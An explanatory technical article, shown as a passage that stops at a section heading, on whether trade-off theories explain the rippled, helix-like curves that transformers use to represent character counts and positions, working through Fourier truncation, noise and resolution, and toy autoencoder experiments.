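# Do trade-off theories explain the rippled curves that transformers use for counts and positions?

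## What is a rippled code, and what is being tested?

Transformers, the neural networks behind language models such as Claude and Llama, read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict what comes next. To do this well, they often need to keep track of a number, such as a token's position in a document or the length of the current line so far. In several models, researchers have found that the network represents such a number with a rippled code, a curve that winds back and forth through a few dimensions, rather than the straight line one might expect. Some researchers think the curve is the best available compromise between competing demands on the network. It could also result from the training text, the way people measure it, or training that never reached a better solution.

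Line wrapping is the standard example. Source code, old emails and court rulings often limit every line to a fixed number of characters. A model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too, even though its input is a list of token codes that doesn't include the tokens' lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses a text with a 50-character limit whose last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, which makes 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the sentence had been about element 50, "tin" would have fitted, bringing the line to 46. With "aluminum", a count just one character too low could lead the model to predict the word instead of the break.

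A transformer represents each token as a long vector, with several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. This running total, called the residual stream, contains the count of 42 along with grammar, topic and everything else the model tracks, so nobody can find the 42 just by looking at one token's vector.

Averaging helps. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and labeled each token with the number of characters since the last line break. Now average the residual stream, at one layer, over all tokens with the label 42. The result is the value mean for 42:

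μ₄₂ = (1/n) · (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

where h₁ to hₙ are the vectors of the n tokens at character 42. Most of what has nothing to do with the count washes out, and 150 counts leave 150 vectors. The price is that single tokens disappear from view. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) includes a warning on this point: tidy means are compatible with messy tokens, for instance with two separate clumps whose average lands in the empty space between them.

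Three tools turn these vectors into something a person can inspect.

- A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's entries plus a constant, with weights that researchers fit so that the output matches the known count. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in the count that the output reproduces. Another version trains 150 probes, one per count, and takes the probe with the highest output as the answer.
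- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on, as Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, define it. Plotting the value means on the first three of these components gives the pictures of helices that fill this literature.
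- The similarity matrix is a table of the cosines (or inner products) between the vectors for every pair of values. It matters whether one subtracts the overall average first, because a large vector common to all counts pushes every cosine toward 1 and can hide the negative ones.

### Three ways to store 150 values

The obvious scheme represents counts along one direction, with count 1 one step from the origin and count 150 at 150 steps. Each step has to be larger than the noise, or the model cannot distinguish 42 from 43. The code's resolution is the smallest difference in value that a reader can recover from a noisy activation. But the vector for 150 is then 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that transformers handle such ranges badly. Their normalization steps rescale vectors to a standard length, so even a very long line is compressed into an arc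 of less than 180 degrees.

There is also a sharper problem when the counts lie on a ray from the origin, as *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) proves. Suppose later weights score each candidate count j by an inner product with a template vector Uⱼ. If the vector for count i is aᵢp, a positive length times a common direction, the score is aᵢ(p·Uⱼ). Changing i multiplies every score by the same positive factor, so the same candidate always wins. Adding a separate constant (a bias) to each candidate's score fixes this. If candidate j has the score ij − j²/2, which equals i²/2 − (i − j)²/2, the right answer j = i always wins. But it beats its neighbors by only ½, while the winning score at count 150 is 11,250. At that count, an error of about a third of one percent in the vector's length is enough to change the answer to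 a neighbor.

At the other extreme, each of the 150 counts gets its own axis, at right angles to all the others. The count is then trivial to read, because every pair of counts is equally far apart. But this code uses 150 dimensions to hold one number, and it loses the order of the counts. Since 42 is no closer to 43 than to 142, a slightly wrong estimate is as bad as a wildly wrong one.

An intermediate option is a curve in a few dimensions, more than one but far fewer than 150. Neighboring counts get similar vectors, all vectors can have about the same length, and the curve can be long without going far from the origin because it bends. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) had described similar options for a vision model that stores the orientation of a curve in an image: one neuron whose activation is the angle, two neurons for its sine and cosine, or about ten neurons that each respond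 to a limited range of angles.

### Ripples and ringing

Ripples and ringing are different things, though writers often mention them together. A rippled curve is a path that oscillates along several directions as the value rises. Ringing is a pattern in the similarity matrix in which the similarity between two values falls below zero and then rises above it again as the values move apart. The term comes from signal processing, where a sharp peak produces a series of fading oscillations. A small example shows how one can occur without the other.

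If count 150 led back to count 1, no two counts would be more than 75 steps apart. We can then place count v on a circle at the angle θ = 2πv/150, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. Two counts whose angles differ by φ have similarity cos φ. As the counts move from 0 to 75 steps apart, their similarity falls from 1 to −1, crossing zero once, between 37 and 38 steps, with no ringing.

Now add two more coordinates, proportional to cos 3θ and sin 3θ, and shrink the first two so that every vector keeps length 1. Seen from the side, the circle has become something like a hat brim that rises and dips three times on the way around. If the new frequency holds a share p of the squared length, the similarity becomes

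(1 − p) cos φ + p cos 3φ = cos φ · (1 − 4p + 4p cos² φ).

The bracket can only turn negative when p exceeds ¼. Below that threshold the curve ripples and does not ring.

| Share p of the second frequency | Distance between neighboring counts | Sign of the similarity as counts move apart | Components for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | positive to 37 steps, then negative | 2 |
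| 0.2 | 0.068 | positive to 37 steps, then negative | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.094 | positive to 18, negative to 37, positive to 56, then negative | 4 |

In the middle row, neighboring points are about 60% further apart than on the plain circle, with vectors of the same length, yet the similarity matrix shows no ringing. So a curve can twist in a PCA plot, rather than lie flat, without any ringing.

### Curve dimension, ripple frequency and monotone component

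Plenty of theories are compatible with "some ripples". To compare them with real networks takes numbers, and three are available.

Curve dimension is the number of principal components needed to capture a stated share of the variance of the value means. It can depend on the share chosen. The middle curve in the table has components that hold 40, 40, 10 and 10% of the variance, so its dimension is 3 at a threshold of 90% and 4 at 95%. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* uses 90%. Sinii and Balagansky instead look for the elbow, the point after which further components add little.

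Ripple frequency is the number of full waves that a coordinate completes between the lowest value and the highest. The period T is the number of characters per wave. One can fit sines and cosines to the value means and see which frequencies explain the most variance. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, train a pair of probes to output cos(2πv/T) and sin(2πv/T) for a chosen T, and the quality of the fit shows how strongly that period is present. A character count does not wrap around, so the number of waves need not be whole. If the waves get longer toward the end of the line, any single frequency is a rough average.

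The third number is the size of the monotone component, the part of the curve along one direction on which position always rises with the value. The idealized helix of Todd and colleagues has one built in. Its coordinates are

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T),

two that go around and one that climbs. The natural measure of size is the share of variance along the climbing direction, and it depends on the frequency: this helix has about 8% of its variance on the third axis if it makes one turn over the whole range, and about 43% if it makes three.

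To find that direction in a trained network, Hindupur and colleagues use the first principal component. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) also reports the best correlation between rank and any of the first three components, because a model that represents many other features may not put order on its leading component. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the projection always rises with rank, and a wave that completes less than half a cycle can be mistaken for a straight line.

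A linear probe's fit does not reveal the size of a curve's monotone component. For example, a closed loop built from waves of one, two and three cycles has a monotone component of zero, because the curve returns to where it began and so no direction can rise all the way along it. Yet a probe can fit a straight ramp over one cycle with an R² of 0.83 by adding up the three waves, since the ramp is itself a sum of sines (its Fourier series). Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a general version, in which a bound on the probe's error shrinks as more waves become available. Hindupur and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a small attention model trained to compute running maxima, where a probe had an R² of 0.981 but its direction had a cosine of only 0.216 with the direction the model used to compare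 numbers.

### The competing explanations

Gurnee and colleagues explain ripples as a way to keep values distinguishable when few dimensions are available. On this capacity-resolution account, a curve that must stay near the origin and use few axes has to bend to keep neighboring values apart. Specifying limits on dimension and noise makes it possible to derive numerical predictions from this idea.

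On the linear-readout account, the curve's shape depends on what later layers must extract with linear maps. Chris Olah sketched the idea in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He noted that the vectors for nearby points on a curve are nearly parallel, so the curve may have to twist more than its topology requires for a linear map to separate them.

The first rival explanation, the text-statistics account, is that the curve reflects how often words for nearby values occur together in text. Karkada and colleagues assume that this frequency depends only on how far apart the values are, and from that they derive sine and cosine coordinates. Their derivation does not rely on a shortage of dimensions.

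According to a measurement account, the ripples come from the analysis, because averaging and PCA can produce wave-shaped components from data that only vary smoothly. Dyer and Kording warn more generally that PCA optimizes a statistical criterion, so the simple pattern it returns need not match the process that produced the data.

Finally, the ripples could be an optimization artifact, caused by the path training took or by ending it too early. A better solution to the same objective would then not have them. Anthropic cautioned that in its 2023 toy model of features arranged around a circle, the arrangement at the smallest length scale might likewise be an optimization failure.

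## What do limits on dimension and noise predict?

The capacity-resolution account starts with an ideal code and then removes dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues arrange the counts in a circle, so that no count is at an edge. They then look for unit vectors such that each count's vector is similar to those of its neighbors and orthogonal to those of all more distant counts. Such vectors exist in 150 dimensions. The account predicts how much of this similarity pattern remains in five or six.

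### Cutting the similarity matrix down

Let f(d) be the ideal similarity between two counts d characters apart. For example, f could fall linearly from 1 at d = 0 to 0 at d = 12 and stay at 0 after that. Because the similarity depends only on distance, each row of the 150 × 150 similarity matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant.

Every circulant matrix has the same eigenvectors, the vectors that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. They are a constant vector, then a cosine and a sine that complete one wave around the circle, then a cosine and a sine that complete two, and so on. The stretch factor (eigenvalue) for n waves is

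λₙ = Σ f(d) cos(2πnd/N),

where the sum runs over all N distances around the circle. This is the nth Fourier coefficient of f. Adding up the waves gives back the original similarity. With φ = 2πd/N,

f(d) = (1/N) · (λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos φ + 2λ₂ cos 2φ + …).

If the network has k dimensions for the count, it gets closest to the ideal matrix, in total squared error, by keeping only the k largest eigenvalues. For one narrow bump, the slow waves have the largest eigenvalues. In the example, λ₀ to λ₃ are 12, 11.8, 11.0 and 9.9. A limit on dimension therefore limits frequency, and the sum stops at some number of waves K. Gurnee and colleagues keep five eigenvectors, which are the constant and a sine and cosine for each of the two lowest frequencies.

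The fast waves had kept the peak narrow and canceled the slow waves everywhere else. Without them, the peak widens, and further out the similarity rings, swinging below zero and back up.

With equal weights the truncated sum has a simple form:

1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ + … + 2 cos Kφ = sin((K + ½)φ) / sin(φ/2).

We can check it by multiplying both sides by sin(φ/2) and replacing each 2 sin(φ/2) cos nφ with sin((n + ½)φ) − sin((n − ½)φ). Everything cancels except the last term. The right-hand side first reaches zero at φ = 2π/(2K + 1), which is N/(2K + 1) characters.

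The results below are calculated from the construction in Gurnee and colleagues' paper, which does not report them. Setting N = 150 and K = 3 gives six dimensions besides the constant, to match the six-dimensional subspace in which the paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku's count. The similarity reaches zero at 150/7, or about 21 characters, falls to −0.23 at 31, crosses zero again at 43 and rises to 0.16 at 53. Using the slightly unequal weights of the straight-line bump moves the first zero only to 22.5, so equal weights are a fair approximation if the ideal peak is narrow. The ideal similarity reaches zero at 12 characters, but a code with so few waves cannot reach it that soon.

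Subtracting the average of all 150 vectors first changes these numbers, because the average is exactly the constant wave. The first zero moves to N/(2K + 2), or 18.75 characters, where the three remaining cosines are those of 45°, 90° and 135° and add up to zero. The trough deepens to −0.44 and the rebound shrinks to 0.02, so researchers measuring the same curve would see a clear second band only if they had not subtracted the average.

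A network gains little from including the constant. *Actionable Neural Representations* (Dorrell, Latham and colleagues, 2022) derives optimal codes for grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. These codes need a constant because neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and the constant uses up activity that could otherwise help distinguish places. Coordinates of the residual stream can be negative, so the centered numbers are probably the better prediction.

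Ringing also depends on how abruptly the weights drop to zero. If the components with one, two and three waves have ¾, ½ and ¼ of the constant's weight, the similarity is proportional to (sin 2φ / sin(φ/2))², which is never negative. The curve still has the same frequencies and the same six dimensions, but it does not ring, and centering doesn't make it ring. Equal weights are therefore an assumption that needs a reason.

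In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 toy networks to compress 1,024 features into between 16 and 512 dimensions and reconstruct them. The networks used nearly all of their capacity. The paper proves that when capacity is full, the features split into clusters, each with its own subspace, and that every dimension within a cluster has the same eigenvalue. If the counts formed one such cluster, their waves would have equal weights. But the toy features have no order, whereas a network that counts has to represent that 42 is next to 43. Equal eigenvalues also don't determine the frequencies, since both waves of 1, 2 and 3 cycles and waves of 1, 3 and 9 cycles satisfy the condition.

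### Lines have ends

Karkada and colleagues derive the waves for a range with two ends, rather than a circle, when similarity decays exponentially with distance. Sines and cosines alternate, and each frequency has one or the other, while on a circle it has both. In an idealized version, wave m completes m/2 cycles over a range of N characters, so its period is 2N/m characters. With N = 150, the sixth wave has a period of 50 characters.

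The six-dimensional circle has the same fastest period as the line, because its last pair of dimensions completes three cycles in 150 characters. The slowest wave differs between the two. On the line it is half a cycle, which rises from one end to the other and gives the curve a monotone component that a closed circle cannot have.

The first zero also hardly moves between the middle of the line and the start. With equal weights and the constant included, it lies 21.4 characters from a count in the exact middle and 23.1 from one at the very start. For other counts near the ends, it shifts by several characters in either direction because each wave reflects off the end.

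Since this derivation needs no shortage of dimensions, sinusoidal coordinates alone are weak evidence that a network is short of them. The shortage adds the cutoff and the nearly equal weights below it. By itself, an exponential similarity on a circle gives wave n a variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²kₙ²), where kₙ is the wave's frequency and σ is the distance over which similarity decays. If σ is large, the wave with two cycles around the circle has about a quarter of the variance of the wave with one, and the wave with three has about a ninth.

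### Noise and the length of the curve

So far, the ideal similarity has been an assumption. Noise gives a reason for it, because counts that are too close together are easily confused. Normalization maps a straight line of counts onto at most half a circle. On a sphere of radius 1, that arc is at most π long, so 150 counts would be only about 0.021 apart. Separating them further requires a longer path, which has to bend more.

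For a code made of waves the length is easy to find. Give wave n the coordinates aₙ cos(kₙv) and aₙ sin(kₙv), where v is the count, aₙ the amplitude and kₙ the frequency in radians per character. Differentiating with respect to v brings down a factor of kₙ, and cos² + sin² = 1 removes the dependence on v:

squared speed = Σ aₙ²kₙ².

The speed is the distance the curve travels per character. All vectors have length 1 if the squared amplitudes add up to 1.

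Engineers face the same problem when they send a single number through a noisy channel. *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes* (Campello, Torezzan and Costa, 2013) uses the same kind of curve and gives the same length formula. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mean squared error at low noise is σ²/L², where σ is the noise in each direction and L is the length of the curve. For 150 counts, the typical error is therefore 150σ/L characters. With σ = 0.1, this is 4.8 characters on a half circle, 2.4 on a full circle, and 1.1 on the curve with one, two and three waves, which has length 13.6.

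Much of that gain comes from the fastest wave, which has a third of the variance but 64% of the squared speed when the waves are weighted equally. In Anthropic's 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah cautioned against treating the remaining principal components as noise when the first few give a clean picture, because the rest may be essential to the geometry. If later components contain faster waves, they may provide most of the resolution.

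The similarity matrix also shows the curve's speed. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) assume that the cosine similarity of nearby values is some function g of their squared distance. They prove that the length of a stretch of curve is then √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the range of values it covers, so the faster similarity drops next to the diagonal, the longer the curve. A narrow diagonal band and a fast curve are therefore the same observation, and a theory that predicts both should not get credit for two predictions.

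Constant speed is best only if all counts matter equally. Campello and colleagues' more general error formula averages σ²/speed² over the values, weighted by how often each occurs. For a curve of fixed length, this average is smallest when the speed at each value is proportional to the cube root of that value's frequency. High counts are rarer than low ones because few lines are long enough to reach, say, a 140th character. If one count is eight times rarer than another, the curve should pass it at half the speed, and the diagonal band there should be twice as wide. The capacity-resolution account is therefore compatible with a band that widens along the line, though the exact widening depends on the line lengths in the training text and on how much errors matter at each count.

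### Why resolution alone picks the wrong curve

Suppose a network only had to distinguish each count from the next. With the aₙ² summing to 1, the squared speed is a weighted average of the kₙ², so the best code would put all the weight on the highest available frequency, forming a circle with no slower waves. For whole counts, that frequency is 75 waves in 150 characters, where the code only distinguishes odd counts from even ones. Even a circle with three waves in 150 characters gives counts 1, 51 and 101 identical vectors.

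The same difficulty arises in studies of the brain. *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* (Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues, 2023) compares simulated neurons that respond at one value (a single-peaked code) with neurons that respond periodically (a periodic code). Fisher information, a standard measure of accuracy, grows with the squared frequency of the response, but it only captures small errors. In one simulation with 600 neurons, the single-peaked code had the lower average error for about the first 30 milliseconds, although its Fisher information was lower. After that, the periodic code had the lower average error, but it still made rare errors that spanned much of the range.

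A similar balance applies to neurons with bell-shaped responses. In *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli*, large errors dominate when each neuron responds to a narrow range of values, and the best response width minimizes the total of large and small errors.

A large error occurs when noise pushes a point on the curve from one lap onto another. Campello and colleagues therefore want a long curve whose laps stay far apart. With two frequencies, the curve lies on a torus with a fixed surface area. The curve's length times the gap between neighboring laps equals that area, so doubling the length halves the gap.

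The table compares some equal-weight codes for 150 counts, with vectors of length 1 and noise of 0.1 in each direction. The values are again calculations from the formulas above, not published measurements.

| Waves around the circle | Dimensions | Typical small error (characters) | Highest later peak in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.00, at 50 characters |
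| 1, 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.00, at 75 characters |
| 4, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.77, at 33 characters |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 1.1 | 0.02, at 53 characters |
| 1, 3, 9 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.50, at 50 characters |

In the last two rows, the code with 1, 3 and 9 waves has less than half the small error of the code with 1, 2 and 3, in the same number of dimensions. But its vectors for counts 50 apart have a similarity of 0.50, which puts them a distance of 1 apart. At a noise of 0.1, the chance that a noisy vector lands closer to the count 50 away than to the correct count is less than one in a million. At a noise of 0.3, it is about 5%, compared with about 1% for the highest later peak of the other code.

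A penalty for large errors rules out a single fast wave, but it does not by itself lead to waves with frequencies 1, 2 and 3. The best frequencies spread out when there is little noise and stay low when there is a lot. Lenninger and colleagues note an earlier suggestion that each period should be a fixed fraction of the one before, which would be a rival prediction for the spectrum.

Dorrell and colleagues get a similar result from an explicit objective, which penalizes pairs of positions with similar codes unless the positions are close together. Exempting close pairs favors low frequencies, while the limited area the animal visits favors high ones, because a wave much longer than that area barely changes within it. The preferred frequencies lie in a band between these extremes. Within the band, frequencies in simple ratios score worse because they return to the same combination of phases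 more often, giving more pairs of positions the same code.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the capacity-resolution account. Waves 1, 2 and 3 follow if the network makes a least-squares fit to a narrow peak of similarity, but they don't follow from good resolution in general. The least-squares target would be easier to defend if the network could tolerate errors of a few characters, because it would then not need faster waves. But in line wrapping a single character can determine whether the next word fits, so that defense is weak without measurements of the network's noise and tolerance for error.

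### Sliding the curve with a matrix

Later layers also have to use the count, which gives a more distinctive prediction. To detect that a line is nearly full, Haiku has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. It does this in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let one token use information from another. A head multiplies the two tokens' vectors by learned matrices and takes the inner product of the results. A high inner product means that one token attends strongly to the other.

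For the head to respond when eight characters remain, it needs a matrix that moves the vector for count 42 eight places along the curve, where it lines up with the vector for width 50. The wave code allows such a matrix, which rotates the one-wave pair of coordinates by 19.2°, the two-wave pair by 38.4° and the three-wave pair by 57.6°. The same rotations move every count forward by eight, including 97 to 105, so one head works for every line width. Because all the vectors have the same length, the inner product is highest when the rotated count vector lines up with the width vector. A code along one direction has no such peak because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, comparing count and width there amounts to multiplying them, and the product keeps growing as they increase.

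Gurnee and colleagues show why truncation preserves this property. Moving every count one place around the circle leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, so this shift maps each pair of waves onto itself, even after the network drops the other pairs. Most tightly packed curves, including the ones that the team's particle simulation settles into, have no single matrix that sends every point to its neighbor. This is plausible because a matrix acting on six dimensions has 36 entries, while doing so for 150 points imposes 900 conditions.

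Conversely, Dorrell and colleagues prove that if a code for a position on a circle has a matrix for every shift, the code must be a mixture of sines and cosines at whole-number frequencies, plus a constant. The sliding requirement therefore narrows the packed curves to wave codes, but something else must determine which frequencies they use and how strong each one is.

However, the matrix doesn't show which of the competing explanations is correct. If a rotation slides a curve along itself, the similarity between two points depends only on their distance along the curve. On a circle, the reverse is also true, so any cause of such similarities, including text statistics, would produce the same matrix.

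On an open line, the best code of a given dimension does not slide exactly. Sliding a cosine produces some sine of the same frequency, and a code of half-waves contains only one of the two. The network can approximate the missing wave with its other waves, but more accurately for some frequencies than others. Along a 150-character line with six half-waves and a constant, the other waves reproduce over 99% of the variance of the slowest wave's missing counterpart, but only about 61% for the fastest. A network that needs accurate sliding would have to use extra dimensions for the missing waves or slide with some error, mostly in the fine detail.

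A matrix can also slide a straight line with an added constant, (1, v), along itself by adding a multiple of the first coordinate to the second. So on an open range, sliding does not exclude a monotone component. But the vectors on this line do not all have the same length, and the inner product of two of them does not peak when their values match.

### The predictions side by side

The linear-readout account gives another reason for extra dimensions. Modell and colleagues point out that an arc in two dimensions is enough if later layers use only the value itself. Their construction uses p + 2 dimensions so that a linear map can read out every polynomial of the value up to order p. On this account, the dimension depends on how many different functions of the count the network reads, so predicting it requires a list of those functions obtained independently of the curve.

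| Version | Curve dimension | Frequencies and weights | Similarity | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated similarity on a circle | 2K after centering | 1 to K waves, nearly equal weights | first zero at N/(2K + 1), or N/(2K + 2) after centering, then ringing | K, and the shape of the ideal peak |
| Truncated similarity on an open line | M after centering | half-waves up to M/2 cycles | much the same in the middle, irregular near the ends | M, and the shape of the ideal peak |
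| Local resolution alone | 2 | only the highest frequency | distant values collide | the highest frequency |
| Resolution with a penalty for large errors | as many as the network can spare | a mixture, more spread out when noise is low | no high peaks far from the diagonal | noise, penalty, dimensions |
| Exact sliding by rotation | 2 per frequency | sines and cosines in pairs, any weights | depends only on distance | number, frequencies and weights of the waves |
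| Linear readout | grows with the number of functions read | depends on the functions | no general prediction | the functions |

No row predicts that the dimension should be six. That prediction would require measuring the noise in the residual stream and the penalty for each added dimension, and the truncation argument includes neither. The argument does predict how the dimension relates to other quantities. If a 150-character count has six dimensions, its fastest wave should have a period of 50 characters, its similarity should first reach zero at roughly 19 to 21 characters, and the six components should have similar variances, with variance dropping sharply after the sixth. With eight dimensions, the period should shrink to 37.5 characters and the first zero should fall between 15 and 17. A network with many dimensions and slow ripples, or one whose variances decline gradually, would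 count against the equal-weight version, even if its curve looked just as twisted in a plot.

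## Do small models with few dimensions form the predicted curves?

Nobody knows how many dimensions a large language model has available to represent a count. Researchers set that number in a small model, so they can test how dimension, ripple frequency and similarity depend on one another. A simulation without training produces roughly the predicted curve. Results from trained models are more mixed, and some models no longer form the curve at all when they have more dimensions.

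### Points on a six-dimensional sphere

Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. The points are ordered in a loop, so point 100 is next to point 1. Each point attracts the six points before it and the six after it, and repels the other 87. At every time step, the forces change the velocities, friction slows the points slightly, and the program rescales each point's vector to length 1 to keep it on the sphere. The points settle into a rippled loop whose similarity matrix has two rings.

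The simulation involves no training, data, task or noise, and the rule that neighbors belong together is an input. It does show that ripples don't depend on the least-squares fit from the last section, since it produces them with a different rule that also keeps neighbors close and pushes everything else apart.

The formula in the paper's appendix doesn't quite fit this description. Inside the attractive zone, the pull between two points d places apart is 1 − (d − 1)/2, divided by the distance between them. Before the division, this is 1 for adjacent points, ½ at two places, zero at three, and negative (repulsion) from four to six, so a program that followed the formula would attract only points one or two places apart. Outside the zone, repulsion falls with the square of the distance, with a limit at very short range. Either the formula has a misprint or the effective zone is narrower than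 six places, which matters for deriving a ripple frequency from the zone's width.

Narrowing the zone or adding dimensions makes the loop more curved and strengthens the ringing. The truncation argument also predicts this effect of the zone's width. In the earlier example of 150 counts, the ideal similarity reached zero at 12 counts, and the eigenvalues for one, two and three cycles were nearly equal. If the similarity reaches zero at 36 counts instead, the eigenvalues are 29.7, 15.8 and 4.2. The three-cycle wave then has about a seventh of the variance of the one-cycle wave, and the curve is much closer to a flat circle.

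Gurnee and colleagues don't give positions or heights for the two rings. For 100 points and equal weights on three waves, the similarity should first reach zero about 12.5 places away. The simulation could provide a numerical test of this prediction, but it has not yet done so.

In three dimensions the points trace something like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the same shape appears in PCA plots that Modell and colleagues made for colors, dates and years. A standard formula for such a seam is

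x = a cos t + b cos 3t, y = a sin t − b sin 3t, z = 2√(ab) sin 2t,

with a + b = 1. The three squares add up to 1 at every t, so the curve stays on the sphere. With a = ¾ and b = ¼ it is about 1.6 times as long as the equator, and the extra length is what separates neighboring points.

This seam fits waves of one, two and three cycles into three dimensions, whereas the wave codes in the last section need six. It needs fewer because z contains a two-cycle sine without the matching cosine. For the same reason, no matrix can slide the seam along itself by one point, although a quarter turn combined with a flip of z slides it by a quarter of its length. So the rule of two dimensions per frequency holds only for codes that a matrix must be able to slide along themselves. A curve that only has to keep its points apart can have faster ripples than its dimension would suggest.

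### The 2023 model and its discrete units

Chris Olah and Josh Batson had tried a trained version of the problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They wanted to know why a vision model uses about ten neurons for the orientation of a curve when a sine and a cosine would do. They placed many features at equal angles around a circle and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The encoder multiplies the input x by a matrix W. The decoder multiplies the result by the transpose of W, adds a bias and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

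x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

For each data point they drew a random angle θ and a random strength m. The feature at angle φ then had the activation

x_φ = m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ πℓ/2, and 0 otherwise.

The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two angles must be before the network should treat them as different. Each data point activates half of the circle at ℓ = 1 and an eighth of the circle at ℓ = ¼. When Olah and Batson varied ℓ, they saw a continuous range of features turn into a set of discrete units, which they called emergent discretization. They described the results as extremely preliminary.

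It helps to work out what the same network would do without the ReLU. A linear autoencoder finds the principal components of its data, and for these data they are the familiar pairs of sines and cosines. The variance of the wave with n cycles is proportional to

(cos(nπℓ/2) / (1 − n²ℓ²))²,

where the fraction takes its limit, π/4, if nℓ = 1. At ℓ = 1 the one-cycle wave has about 5.6 times the variance of the two-cycle wave, and the three-cycle wave has none. At ℓ = ¼ the first three waves have relative variances of 0.97, 0.89 and 0.77, close to the equal weights that produce strong ripples. A linear network with six dimensions would therefore go from a nearly flat circle to a rippled one as ℓ shrinks. The discrete units must come from the ReLU or from the training process.

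### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied what the ReLU changes. They used the same kind of autoencoder, but with features that tend to occur together. If feature i has the vector wᵢ and the activation fᵢ, its reconstruction is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all other features. The sum is called interference, because it is what the other active features add to feature i's output.

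For unrelated features, interference is noise. The network can handle it by keeping each vector near length 1, making the inner products small or negative, and using a negative bias so that the ReLU removes what is left. In this setting, Ivanov and colleagues found features arranged in triangles, polygons and other regular shapes, not in rippled curves.

Interference between related features can help reconstruct them. In an autoencoder trained on which words appear in Wikipedia passages, the word "December" adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas". In the extreme case, the data vary along no more directions than the network has hidden dimensions, so PCA reconstructs everything without a ReLU. The interference on feature i is then exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, the part of fᵢ that its own vector wᵢ does not reconstruct.

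The PCA solution also uses smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires a vector of about length 1 for every feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. In the PCA solution, they add up to the number of hidden dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with filtering and 1,000 with PCA. A narrow bottleneck or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) therefore pushes even a ReLU network toward the PCA solution.

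### Twelve months in two to twelve dimensions

Prieto and colleagues then trained networks with a bottleneck of 2 to 12 hidden dimensions on 12 artificial features that stand for the months. To make each data point, they picked a month, added a little noise to its angle on the circle, and switched each feature on at random, with a higher probability for months near the noisy angle.

With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network placed the months in a circle, as PCA does. It matched the linear network most closely at two and three dimensions. From six to ten dimensions, it instead formed antipodal pairs, in which two features share an axis but point in opposite directions. Activating one feature gives the other a negative input, which the ReLU sets to zero. With 12 dimensions, every month had its own axis.

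The truncation argument predicts that the six-dimensional network would instead use waves of one, two and three cycles, with neighboring months still similar. The negative correlation within each pair suggests that the pairs are opposite months. If so, the similarity is 1 for a month with itself, −1 for months six apart and 0 for all others. The Fourier coefficients of this pattern are equal for waves of one, three and five cycles and zero for the rest. The network would then have six equally weighted dimensions and three frequencies, but January would be no more similar to February than to April.

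This is partly due to the data. With the default settings in the paper's appendix, the two-cycle wave has about a tenth as much shared variance as the one-cycle wave, and the three-cycle wave has less than a hundredth as much. Most of the remaining variance is random, because each month switches on or off independently once the angle is fixed. After about four dimensions, ripples have hardly any shared structure left to capture, and the network gains more by storing the months separately.

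Autoencoders trained on Wikipedia showed a hint of a ripple. Their vectors for the months form a circle in the first two principal components, and the third component undulates around it. Text statistics could also produce that undulation, since neighboring months often appear in the same passage. As Prieto and colleagues widened the bottleneck, the months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order. Whether an ordered family of words forms a curve at a given width can therefore depend on how common the words are and how they occur together.

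A passage can mention both January and February, but a token never has a character count of both 42 and 43, so the features for those counts can't help reconstruct each other by occurring together. Prieto and colleagues explain such cases separately. A network may represent a number, such as a sine or a coordinate, because it needs that number for a calculation. They trained a network to add integers modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. No two integers occurred together more often than others, yet the learned vectors contained circles. Accuracy was still 94% when the team kept only the sine and cosine directions and averaged out the rest, but it fell to 3% when they removed those directions instead. This supports the linear-readout account, but only for a task in which the useful functions are known to be sines and cosines.

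### A bottleneck trained to judge distance

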